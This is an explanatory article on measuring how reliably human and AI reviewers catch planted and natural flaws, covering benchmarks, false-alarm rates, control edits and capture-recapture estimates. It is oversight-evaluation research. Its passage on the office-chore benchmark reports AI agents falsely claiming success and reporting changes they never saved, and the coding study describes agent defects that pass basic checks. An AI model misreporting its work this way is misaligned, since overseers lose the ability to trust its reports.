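Both matter because clean copies can contain many flaws. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* had AI systems review clean copies of 30 recent preprints, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning. AI judges and software then assessed each clear objection. For most of the systems, under 10 percent of the objections were clearly false, and the rest were confirmed or ambiguous. Skepthical, a reviewer built by the same team, raised 106 objections to the astrophysics papers. Only three were clearly false, but a scorer who treated every objection to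 a clean copy as a false alarm would have counted all 106.

The mathematical objections were much less reliable. Among the stronger systems, 30 percent of these objections were clearly false in astrophysics and 67 percent in machine learning. Skepthical's mathematics module helped make these judgements, which may have favoured Skepthical over the other systems. No human expert checked the judgements, so the number of natural flaws in the papers remains uncertain.

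### Ways to check a planted flaw

Tests are easy to run on programs, and if the original passes a test that the altered copy fails, the result shows how the change affected the program's behaviour. The test itself may be wrong, however, which would make this evidence unreliable.

A proof checker gives firmer evidence that an argument works, but a failed check does not show that the argument's conclusion is false. Wang and colleagues used only equivalent programs, so every proof they asked for had a true conclusion. But the checker rejected 436 of the 1,000 first attempts, including 170 whose format it could not read. To confirm that a planted statement is false, the planter needs a counterexample or a proof of the opposite.

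A second language model can check flaws in prose, where neither tests nor proof checkers apply. But it may make the same mistakes as the model that planted the flaws and accept harmless edits as real ones. Nguyen and colleagues found seven doubtful errors among 40 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had screened. The second model may also reject real flaws that are too hard for it to recognize, which would remove some of the hardest flaws and make the set easier for similar models.

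Independent experts can catch both kinds of mistake, as when researchers checked a sample of the errors that Xi and colleagues created, but their time is expensive and they often disagree. They give the strongest evidence when they describe the flaw before seeing the planter's explanation, because an expert who reads the explanation first may accept it just because it sounds plausible.

### FindTheFlaws

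Recchia and colleagues relied heavily on experts for FindTheFlaws, released in March 2025 and published in revised form at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. FindTheFlaws contains five groups of questions with worked answers or arguments. One group, CELS, covers law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammatical rules. The last column below shows the share of recorded errors that the best model correctly identified. The models tested, such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, date from the first half of 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them.

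| Dataset | Origin of the flaws | Who or what checked them | Best model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified TheoremQA (maths, physics, engineering, computing, finance) | Planted | The researchers | 87.4% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (advanced science) | Planted | Scientists, most with PhDs | 69.1% |
| Python650 (arguments about programs) | Planted bugs in programs; natural flaws in arguments | Tests for programs; two programmers for arguments | 76.8% |
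| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | Natural | Two clinicians and an answer key | 80.4% |
| CELS Law | Natural | Three lawyers | 81.9% |
| CELS Lojban | Natural | Two experienced speakers | 86.6% |
| CELS Surgery | Natural | Two doctors | 81.9% |

The term "natural" needs some qualification. The medical flaws come from GPT-4's own attempts to answer difficult questions. For CELS and many of the Python arguments, the researchers told a model which side to defend, so it sometimes had to argue for something false, though nobody chose the particular errors it made.

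The researchers took 187 TheoremQA questions with expert solutions and had GPT-4 corrupt each solution. After laborious checking, they kept only 95, because some original solutions had mistakes or too little detail to verify, and some of the planted errors were unreasonable. Four of the corrupted solutions they kept still reached the right answer by coincidence, so anyone checking only final answers would have mistaken those changes for harmless ones.

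For the science questions, experts revised GPT-4's flawed drafts in 165 of 198 cases. They tried to write errors that could fool a non-expert with internet access, and to make the first error one that other experts would agree on. The researchers then set aside seven questions because the experts disputed the original answers.

For the Python programs, the researchers ran every corrupted version on the original tests and kept only those with a confirmed bug. Two programmers then judged each program, and anyone who thought a program was wrong had to supply an input that it failed on. In 32 cases they disagreed with each other or with the expected verdict, and a computer science lecturer decided. The programmers also found faults in 323 of the 648 arguments that reached the correct verdict on a program.

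The natural flaws were harder to confirm. The clinicians, who did not see the answer key, spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither clinician chose the answer in the key, and the researchers excluded these from the scores because they couldn't tell who was right. In CELS, the researchers also excluded the 890 of 4,843 sentences (18 percent) that only one reviewer objected to. The remaining natural flaws are therefore ones that experts agreed on.

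The scores also depend heavily on the recorded explanation. Programmers who assessed the Python arguments reached the right verdict 92 percent of the time, but gave the recorded explanation for only 60 percent of the flawed arguments. A single clinician gave it for 34 percent of the medical errors. In the remaining cases, the expert may have missed the error, described a different problem, or described the same one in different words.

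To separate these possibilities on the planted sets, Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct and flawed solutions together and asked it to identify the first error. Its answer matched the recorded error for 90.5 percent of the TheoremQA solutions, but only 78.5 percent of the science ones. The best unaided score on the science questions was 69.1 percent, which is much closer to 78.5 percent than to 100 percent. Some of the apparent misses were probably disagreements about where the error began.

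Models did worst on the Python arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. The best model identified 40.1 percent of the recorded errors, and the programmers identified 26.4 percent. Disagreement between the experts again makes it hard to tell how many errors the models really missed.

### When no expert can judge the work

All of these datasets depended on people who could work out what was wrong, given enough time. When no expert can judge the work, the planter can use only flaws that are evident from the edit itself, such as a total that doesn't match its parts, a theorem with an easy counterexample, or a conclusion that contradicts the reported result. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) takes this approach, inserting contradictions into research papers so that what a reviewer should find is clearly defined.

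Such flaws do not include errors of judgement. In the bus-lane argument, a planter could replace the neighbouring town with one farther away. Whether that makes the comparison worse depends on both towns' roads, jobs and weather, and on what else changed there during those months. If nobody can settle the question, the planter cannot count the replacement as a flaw. An overseer could then score well by checking that each argument is internally consistent, and still approve one that rests on a bad comparison.

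## Running the review and scoring what the overseer reports

Detection rates for the same planted flaws can differ considerably depending on how the researcher runs the review. Alharbi tested two AI reviewers on the same 145 errors. They caught 12 percent after an ordinary request for a review and 22 percent after one that told them to cross-check the manuscript.

### What to tell the overseer

Asking the overseer to look for errors, rather than to write an ordinary review, lets them spend all their effort on finding errors. An ordinary review also covers originality, clarity and importance, and most reviews mention only a handful of points. In pilot tests for *ReviewerGPT?*, Liu and Shah (2023) noticed that language models did better when asked a specific question, such as what errors a paper contained, than when asked to write a review. They then wrote 13 short computer science papers with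 one deliberate error each and asked GPT-4, now long out of date, to check them. It found 7 of the errors.

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested systems that write ordinary reviews. They altered papers so that the results no longer supported the claims, and found that this had no significant effect on the reviews. The reviews alone don't show whether the systems missed the faults or noticed them and wrote about something else.

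*ProReviewer* gives some evidence on this, because the system it describes keeps a log. The system reads a paper section by section, records claims and doubts as it goes, and writes its review from those entries. The researchers tested it on 115 of Dycke and Gurevych's altered papers and counted an error as caught only if the review listed it as a weakness. In June 2026, the system caught 27 percent of the errors, compared with 21 percent for the best competitor.

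The researchers then looked at 50 altered conclusions that the system had missed. In 44 percent of them, the log had recorded the inconsistency, but the review listed other weaknesses instead, such as missing comparisons with earlier methods. If those cases are typical, counting the log entries as catches would raise the detection rate for conclusions from 27 percent to about 59 percent. The log helped less with altered results. In about half of the cases the system missed, it had never compared the changed number with the table or figure that contradicted it.

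An editor who reads only the review needs the lower figure, because they won't see doubts recorded only in the log. The higher figure is closer to what the system can notice, though some log entries are wrong. Two people checked 172 entries cited in the system's reviews and found that 22 misrepresented the paper.

Asking directly for errors should bring out more of these doubts, but it can also give hints. In the second request, Alharbi told the models to check numbers in the abstract against the results and to compare claims about figures with the images. These checks covered some of the main kinds of error Alharbi had planted, so the request indicated roughly where to look. Alharbi also used this request only on altered manuscripts, so the experiment can't show whether it also increased false alarms. Both models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, are well behind the current best.

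Telling the overseer how many flaws there are gives away even more. An overseer who knows that the bus-lane argument contains exactly one error, and who has cleared nine of its ten steps, can infer that the error is in the tenth. They also know to keep looking until they find it and to stop once they have. A reviewer in ordinary work doesn't have this information. The safest choice is to give the overseer the instructions they would get in practice, and to test a direct request for errors as a separate condition.

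### Journal referees

Medical journals were planting errors in manuscripts long before anyone used AI reviewers. For *Effect on the quality of peer review of blinding reviewers and asking them to sign their reports*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that the BMJ had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's referees. The 221 who returned a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor asking referees to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number. One group of referees did not know they were in a study, and their average was not notably different either.

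A larger trial tested whether training helps. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 BMJ referees received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The researchers randomly assigned the referees to a workshop, a self-taught course or no training. On the first paper, before any training, referees found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29 percent. The average across all three groups was 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third.

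An earlier report on the same trial, *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), shows that the two trained groups found 3.14 and 2.96 major errors in the second paper, while the untrained group found 2.13. About six months later, the benefit of training was no longer apparent.

Trained referees were also more likely to recommend rejecting the second paper. They may have understood its faults better, or training may have made them harsher. Since every paper in the trial was full of errors, nobody could check whether the trained referees would also have rejected sound papers more often.

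These averages may also understate what the referees noticed. The error they reported most often was biased randomisation, where the fictional researchers had not assigned patients to treatments fairly. More than 60 percent of the referees who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with under 40 percent of the others. A referee who has found such a serious error has little reason to list eight more. Unlike ProReviewer, the referees left no log of what they noticed but did not write down.

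### How often flaws appear

People miss more of what they are searching for when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, 16 percent when one in ten did, and 30 percent when one in a hundred did. When targets are rare, "nothing there" is almost always the right answer, so people give it sooner and want more evidence before reporting a target.

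Trained screeners show the effect too. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new American airport screeners on simulated bags. The screeners found a larger share of the threats when half the bags contained one than when 5 percent or fewer did. After a block with frequent threats and feedback on each answer, they did better on the next block with rare threats than they had at the start.

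Real weapons are so rare at airports that most of the threats a screener sees are fictitious ones inserted by threat image projection. These insertions therefore set how often the screener encounters a threat. As long as they continue and the screener can't tell them from real threats, the screener's score on them is measured at the same threat frequency as the search for real weapons. A one-off test full of planted flaws will probably overestimate how many flaws an overseer catches, because flaws are rare in the work the overseer returns to afterward.

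The problem is worst when every item in the test has a flaw. A person will soon learn that there is always something to find, and will keep searching when they would normally have given up. Adding clean copies helps, but matching the flaw rate of ordinary use can require many items. If 2 percent of ordinary work is flawed, a test with 50 flawed items would need 2,500 items in total. An option that needs fewer items is to run the test at two flaw rates, say a half and then a tenth, and see how much detection falls.

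Recent experience may also affect how many flaws an overseer catches. *Looks Fine to Me* describes a study of 36 people supervising a coding agent. Two of every three tasks contained a defect, and the basic checks passed despite the silent defects. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39 percent. They fixed 28 percent in the first round of three tasks and 51 percent in the second, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. One participant recalled failing a task that had seemed fine, suspecting a trap, and checking more thoroughly from then on. Practice with the tasks could also explain some of the improvement.

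Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task that had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when they had done one correct task in between. Those 11 came from only six people, and the tasks differed in difficulty, so this is weak evidence that a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time. Overall, participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one. Still, a researcher who gives every overseer the items in the same order risks confusing a flaw's difficulty with the effect of its position.

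It is unclear whether AI reviewers show a prevalence effect. A model that reviews each paper in a separate conversation has no memory of the previous ones, so it can't learn from them to expect flaws. It could still get that expectation from its training or from the wording of the request. A model that reviews several papers in one conversation could also get it from the earlier papers.

The closest evidence comes from *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, in which almost every altered paper contained four errors. The AI reviewers caught 47 percent of errors when the worst other error in the same paper was subtle, 50 percent when it was clear and 45 percent when it was blatant. These differences are small enough to be chance, which suggests that a blatant error does not distract an AI reviewer much from a subtle one. Every altered paper had at least three errors, so the result doesn't show how well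 reviewers catch an error that appears alone. A direct test would give a model twenty papers in one conversation, with either one or ten of them flawed, and compare how often it catches the same flaw in each case.

### What counts as a catch

Suppose an overseer reads the altered bus-lane argument and writes that "the effect of the lane is overstated". That is true because of the flaw planted in step 7, but the overseer might write the same about any argument of this kind. Another overseer quotes step 7 but complains only that it is badly worded. The scorer needs a rule for such cases before reading any reviews, because it is easy to be generous once you know the answer. Alharbi required a review to identify both where the error was and what was wrong with it, so neither complaint would count.

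When an overseer can also act on a flaw, the researcher has to decide how far the overseer must get for the flaw to count as caught. *Looks Fine to Me* follows participants through each stage. One task was to write code that kept a running total of a customer's charges, and the silent defect was that the code ignored refunds. Running the provided example would not expose the defect, but testing a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

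| What participants did on the 71 silent-defect tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect this way | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28. The detection rate would be 49 percent if participants only had to expose the defect, about 42 percent if they had to recognise it, and 39 percent if they had to fix it. Most participants checked the agent's work, but in 23 tasks they ran only generic checks, such as rerunning the same example or telling the agent to check its own code.

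Participants' confidence would not have been a good substitute for any of these measures, because they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. The time they took was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they didn't.

Large experiments now use language models to match complaints to flaws. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each read a review alongside the record of planted errors and voted on whether the review had caught each one. In uncertain cases, one of them checked again using the full paper. All three agreed on the first vote in 93.5 percent of 4,084 decisions, and they showed no tendency to favour reviews by models from their own company.

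Models can agree and still be wrong, so one of the researchers scored all the reviews of one paper without seeing the models' votes. The researcher agreed with the models on 127 of 132 decisions. In each of the other five, the models credited a catch that the researcher rejected, so they overstated the detection rate for that paper, at 34.8 percent instead of 31.1. This is limited evidence because it comes from one paper and one person.

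It is much harder to decide whether a complaint about a clean copy is a false alarm, because there is no record of planted errors to compare it with. The correlation between pairs of judges (where 1 is perfect agreement) was at least 0.90 when they matched complaints to planted errors, but between 0.32 and 0.58 when they judged general complaints about clean copies.

### Why a detection rate needs a false alarm rate

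A reviewer can raise its detection rate just by flagging more work as faulty. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) therefore paired each faulty item with a clean one. They built 637 pairs from records of an AI agent doing office chores, such as updating a savings report. The pairs covered 13 kinds of fault, including false claims of success and changes that the agent reported but never saved. The researchers compared their own checking system, Sauron, with four others, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Three of the four normally get no record of the agent's actions, so the researchers also ran versions of two of them, Gandalf and Autorubric, that got one.

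| System | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 95 |
| Autorubric, with record of actions | 84% | 13% | 71 |
| Gandalf, with record of actions | 74% | 7% | 67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 36 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | 9 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 8 |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | −17 |

A system earns no credit in the last column for flagging at random. One that flags everything scores 100 − 100 = 0, and so does one that flags a random half of the items. Archipelago caught 58 percent of the faults but scored barely better than random flagging. Agent-as-a-Judge caught more faults than Gandalf did when Gandalf had the record of actions, so it would rank higher on detection alone, but it flagged six times as many clean items.

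False alarms matter even more when flaws are rare. Suppose an office uses these systems on 1,000 pieces of work, of which 20 are faulty. At the rates in the table, Agent-as-a-Judge would flag about 16 of the faulty pieces and 412 of the clean ones, so someone would have to check 428 pieces to find 16 faulty ones. Gandalf with the record would flag about 15 faulty pieces and 69 clean ones. Half of Sauron's 39 or so flags would be false alarms, compared with 2 percent in the test, where half of the pieces were faulty.

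Subtracting the false alarm rate from the catch rate also treats a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad, which they rarely are. A hospital may be willing to check 400 harmless records to find one more dangerous error, while an editor who received 400 unfounded complaints would probably stop reading them. Reporting both rates is more useful because it lets readers weigh them.

### Twelve AI reviewers and 357 errors

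*Auditing AI peer reviewers*, published in November 2026, measures false alarms differently, as the share of clearly false complaints among all those an AI reviewer makes about clean copies. The researchers made three altered copies of each of 30 preprints. They planted four errors in almost every copy, one each in a citation, the numbers and the mathematics, and one "general issue" such as a contradiction between sections. Each type of error was subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. One astrophysics paper had too few equations for the mathematical errors, so the total was 357 errors.

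They tested twelve reviewing systems. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reviewed the papers with a one-sentence request for a referee report, and again with nearly 6,000 words of instructions on how to check a paper. Claude Code, which lets Claude Opus 4.7 run programs and fetch papers, also reviewed them with both prompts. Skepthical, the team's own reviewer, combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with software that checks calculations. All three companies have since released newer models.

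| System | Errors caught: astrophysics | Errors caught: machine learning | False complaints: astrophysics | False complaints: machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, short request | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5, short request | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
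| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short request | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, long instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
| Claude Code, short request | 28.8% | 34.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5% | 6.8% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |

The other three were public reviewing tools. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer caught 40.7 percent of the astrophysics errors, and the researchers did not run it on the machine learning papers. Two small open models, OpenReviewer-8B and the PaperAudit-Bench detector, caught under 3 percent of the errors in either field and had the highest shares of false complaints. Because each field had only 15 papers, most rates in the table are uncertain by five to nine percentage points in either direction.

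The instructions changed how Claude Code worked as well as what it reported. It read the paper and replied when given the short request, but the long instructions led it to write and run programs to check the numbers. It then caught 91 percent of the numerical errors in astrophysics, compared with 42 percent under the short request. It never opened a cited paper, although it could have. Skepthical always opens the cited papers it selects, and it caught 47 percent of the citation errors in astrophysics, while none of the other eleven systems caught more than 27 percent. In machine learning, several models did at least as well as Skepthical without opening the cited papers, probably because they already knew the literature.

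The researchers also tried a third prompt of 471 words, which named the four kinds of error and gave brief examples. On the astrophysics papers, this raised GPT-5.5's detection rate from 60.5 to 68.9 percent, higher than with the long instructions and close to Skepthical's. But the share of false complaints also rose, from 8.7 to 17.1 percent, mostly because of unfounded objections to the mathematics. Someone who looked only at detection would have picked this prompt and gotten five times the share of false complaints that the long instructions produced. Alharbi's experiment could not measure this risk.

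The share of complaints that are false can also mislead, because it depends on how many sound complaints the reviewer makes. On the machine-learning papers, the long instructions reduced GPT-5.5's false complaints from 12 to 9 but also reduced its total complaints from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9 to 13 percent. A reviewer could lower its share by padding each review with safe remarks about unclear wording. Such padding would not lower the number of false complaints per clean paper, which here fell from 0.8 to 0.6.

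The severity labels also need care, because an error's severity is separate from how hard it is to spot. On general issues in machine learning, the capable systems caught an average of 71 percent of subtle errors, 45 percent of clear ones and 81 percent of blatant ones. The subtle errors were things like "affect" in place of "effect", which are trivial but easy to spot, while the clear ones included a method that didn't match the results. A total that counts typos alongside broken arguments is therefore a poor measure of whether the reviewer would catch an error that matters.

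Some of the citation errors may not have been errors. The software that accepted each edit checked that the text had changed and that the paper still compiled, but not that the new version was wrong. In one example of a subtle error, the original described a model from an earlier paper as "Schechter-like", and the altered copy left that word out, which made the sentence less informative but still true. Edits like this may be part of the reason the capable systems caught only 9 percent of the subtle citation errors in astrophysics.

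### Harmless edits as controls

Clean copies show how often an overseer objects to unedited work, but not whether the overseer reacted to a planted flaw or to the edit that introduced it. A rewritten sentence may be longer than its neighbours, use a different word for the same thing or sound more like a language model than the rest of the paper. An overseer who notices that the passage is odd may object to it without understanding what is wrong.

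A researcher can test for this with a third version of the work that has a harmless edit in the same place as the flaw. The edit should be about as long as the flaw and come from the same person or model. For example, where the original step 7 of the bus-lane argument credits the lane with 15 of the 20 percentage points, the harmless version could credit it with "three quarters of the 20-point fall", which is the same amount.

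Suppose a researcher makes these three versions of 100 arguments, and the overseer objects to the edited step in 60 of the flawed versions, 20 of the harmless ones and 5 of the originals. Comparing the flawed versions with the originals suggests that the flaw accounts for 55 objections. But the harmless versions also drew 15 more objections than the originals, so about 15 of the 55 come from the editing and 40 from the flaw itself. The overseer must not see two versions of the same argument, or they could find the change by comparing them. Each version can go to a different group of people, or an AI reviewer can read each one in a separate conversation.

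A strict rule about what counts as a catch partly serves the same purpose, since an overseer who only finds a sentence odd can't say what is wrong with it. Harmless edits matter most when the overseer gives only a verdict, such as "approve" or "reject", because the scorer then has no explanation to check. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* requires explanations but includes no harmless edits, so its false alarm rates apply to text that no model had rewritten.

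Equivalent mutants make good controls for code, although they are a nuisance when a researcher mistakes them for flaws. Swapping `>` and `>=` is harmless in a function that returns the larger of two numbers, but not in the shop's program. An overseer who objects only to the second swap has worked out what the symbol does, while one who objects to both has just noticed an unusual symbol. The researcher has to check that the control is harmless, as well as that the flaw is real, because an overseer who finds a real fault in a control will be scored as raising a false alarm.

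## From catches to an estimate of the flaws that remain

If an overseer catches *k* of *n* planted flaws, the measured detection rate is *k*/*n*. An overseer who catches 71 of 100 has a measured rate of 71 percent, but could easily have caught 65 or 77 of another 100 flaws of the same kind. A confidence interval shows which true rates fit the result. The Wilson interval, a standard choice for proportions, includes every true rate *q* that differs from the measured rate by no more than

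1.96 × √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*)

The 1.96 makes this a 95 percent interval, meaning that about 95 in 100 intervals calculated this way contain the true rate. For 71 catches in 100, the interval runs from about 61 to 79 percent. The upper end is 79 because the formula gives 8 points at a true rate of 79 percent, and 71 is 8 points lower.

An overseer who catches every planted flaw may still miss others. One who misses 3 percent of flaws has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 100 planted ones (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). A researcher who sees no misses in 100 therefore can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 3 percent. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 percent by the same standard takes about 300 planted flaws and no misses.

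These calculations treat every flaw as a separate trial, but flaws often share a document. An overseer who doesn't understand a paper's statistics may miss several of its errors for that one reason. Suppose a researcher plants ten flaws in each of ten papers, and the results for two flaws in the same paper have a correlation of 0.1. The 100 flaws then carry about as much information as 53 independent ones (100 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.1)), and the interval for 71 percent widens to about 58 to 81 percent.

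Nguyen and colleagues allowed for this by repeatedly drawing whole papers at random, with some appearing more than once, and recalculating the catch rate each time. For GPT-5.5 with OpenAIReview, which caught 71.6 percent of the errors, this gave an interval of 65.6 to 76.9 percent. Alharbi had a related problem because several reviews covered the same 145 errors, and grouped the results by error so that a repeat review didn't count as a new error.

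### Mills's estimate

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits Harlan Mills with the idea of using planted errors to estimate the number of unplanted ones, and works out the statistics.

Suppose a researcher plants *S* flaws in some work. The overseer finds *s* of them, along with *n* natural flaws that somebody has confirmed. If the overseer catches the same share of natural flaws as of planted ones, then *n*/*N* = *s*/*S*, where *N* is the unknown number of natural flaws. Rearranging gives

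*N* = *nS*/*s*

Suppose an overseer catches 150 of 200 planted flaws and finds 30 natural ones. The detection rate is 75 percent, so the estimated total is 30 × 200 ÷ 150 = 40 natural flaws, of which the overseer missed 10.

The estimate of 10 missed flaws is uncertain even if the overseer's true catch rate is exactly 75 percent for both kinds of flaw, because chance affects how many natural flaws the overseer catches. Thirty catches would not be surprising with as few as 34 natural flaws or as many as 48, so the number missed could be anywhere from 4 to 18. Planting 2,000 flaws instead of 200 would measure the catch rate more precisely but would barely narrow this range, since most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of natural flaws.

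The error can be much larger if the overseer catches natural flaws at a different rate from planted ones. If it catches 40 percent of natural flaws, its 30 catches imply 30 ÷ 0.4 = 75 natural flaws, of which it missed 45. The researcher would still see that it caught 150 of 200 planted flaws and 30 natural ones, and would still report that 10 natural flaws remained.

The table shows how this and other mistakes affect the example. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest as before.

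| What went wrong | Correct total | The estimate of 40 is |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer catches only 40% of natural flaws | 75 | Too low |
| The overseer catches 90% of natural flaws | 33 | Too high |
| 20 of the planted changes were harmless, and the overseer ignored them | 36 | Too high |
| The scorer wrongly credited 30 of the 150 planted catches | 50 | Too low |
| 6 of the 30 natural flaws were false alarms | 32 | Too high |
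| The scorer dismissed 6 more natural flaws that were real | 48 | Too low |

More careful checking can fix the last four mistakes but not a difference between the two detection rates, because that difference depends on natural flaws the overseer never reported.

Planting many flaws can also change how well the overseer works. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) reports tests of AI models on files with known security vulnerabilities. In C programs, Llama-3.3-70B, now an old model, found 94 percent of the vulnerabilities when each file had one and 46 percent when each had nine. *MultiVulnBench*, by Gupta, Pushkar and colleagues, reports the same pattern across 20,000 files.

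If crowding lowers the detection rates for planted and natural flaws equally, Mills's estimate still works for the document with the planted flaws. But the measured rate would be too low for an ordinary document, which has fewer flaws. And if the overseer stops after reporting a few flaws, it may report conspicuous planted flaws instead of natural ones, which would make the estimate of natural flaws too low.

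### Using two reviewers instead of planting

One can estimate the number of flaws without planting any. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (Klazar, 2025) traces one such method, for counting misprints, to the mathematician George Pólya in 1975. Two proofreaders check the same text separately. If one finds *a* errors, the other finds *b*, and *c* of these errors were found by both, the estimated total is *ab*/*c*.

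The reasoning is the same as Mills's, with one reviewer's catches in place of the planted flaws. Suppose Reviewer A finds 30 flaws, Reviewer B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B has caught 18 of A's 30, or 60 percent. If B also caught 60 percent of all the flaws, there are 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 flaws in total. The two reviewers have found 36 different flaws between them, so 4 remain.

Ecologists call this *capture–recapture*. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many in the next catch are marked. Software engineers began using it for inspections in 1992.

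The estimate is unstable when few flaws appear on both lists. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* gives an example in which two reviewers each find 25 errors, 4 of them in common. The formula gives 156 errors, with a 90 percent interval of 88 to 328. A common correction by the statistician Douglas Chapman, (*a* + 1)(*b* + 1)/(*c* + 1) − 1, lowers the estimate to 134 but doesn't make the data more informative.

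Capture–recapture fails more seriously when both reviewers miss the same flaws. Suppose a batch contains 60 obvious flaws and 40 subtle ones, and each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones. On average, each reviewer finds 54 + 4 = 58 flaws, and both find 0.9 × 0.9 × 60 = 48.6 of the obvious flaws and 0.1 × 0.1 × 40 = 0.4 of the subtle ones, or 49 in total.

The estimate is then 58 × 58 ÷ 49 = 69 flaws, although there are 100. The reviewers have found 67 different flaws between them, so the estimate implies that only 2 remain when there are 33. Both reviewers find the same easy flaws, and the large overlap makes them appear thorough.

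Researchers ran into this problem when they applied the method to software inspections. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, note that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because real inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the underestimates were substantial.

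The results may not show that anything is wrong. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, used capture–recapture to count actions that AI agents took but their logs missed. When the only two logs lost records in the same outages, the 95 percent interval contained the true number in 10 of 277 usable runs. Theodoro then added a record of the state in which the agents left the system. Later actions can overwrite the effects of earlier ones, so this record misses actions for a different reason than the logs do. With it, the interval contained the true number in 269 runs. By analogy, two reviewers who fail for different reasons, such as one who reads the paper and one who reruns its analysis, should give a better estimate than two who read it the same way.

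AI reviewers may often share blind spots. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The overlap between pairs of AI reviewers was 21.0 percent, compared with 3.1 percent between pairs of human reviewers. The AI reviewers ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. High overlap alone doesn't prove that the AI reviewers missed the same flaws, since two excellent reviewers would also agree a lot. But capture–recapture would tend to give a low estimate of the total number of flaws whether the reviewers were excellent or merely similar.

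Running the same model twice is an extreme case. When Litvak ran the same papers through each model three times, the repeats found no additional errors. If two runs both catch the same 71 of 100 errors, the formula gives an estimated total of 71 × 71 ÷ 71 = 71, which implies that no errors remain even though 29 do.

Some problems push the estimate up instead. If one reviewer mostly finds statistical errors and the other mostly finds errors in proofs, their lists will barely overlap and the estimate will be too high. False alarms have the same effect when only one reviewer raises them. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes the equivalent problem in ecology, where mistakes in reading an animal's DNA create "ghost" animals that nobody catches again.

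AI reviewers produce many reports that could act like these ghosts. The security company Snyk (2026) scanned the same code repeatedly and looked at what Claude reported beyond Snyk's own list of known problems. Of 161 such reports, 80 appeared in only one of five identical runs. Some of these may be real flaws, so somebody has to check them before using them in an estimate.

Researchers can test whether capture–recapture is working by applying the formula to the planted flaws alone, since they know how many there are. If two overseers review work containing 100 planted flaws and the formula gives an estimate of 69, the overseers probably share blind spots, and their estimate for natural flaws is likely to be too low as well. A correct estimate is weaker evidence that the method works, because the overseers may both miss kinds of flaws that weren't planted.

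### Litvak's 100 errors

Litvak's benchmark, published in November 2026, shows how much using several reviewers can improve on using one. Litvak listed 62 types of error in experimental psychology, from faulty statistics to overly broad conclusions, and used the list to plant ten errors in each of ten papers. An AI model judged whether each system's comments matched the planted errors. The models ran in March and June 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial reviewing tools.

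| System | Run in 2026 | Errors caught (of 100) | Comments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | March | 56 | 278 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | June | 52 | 227 |
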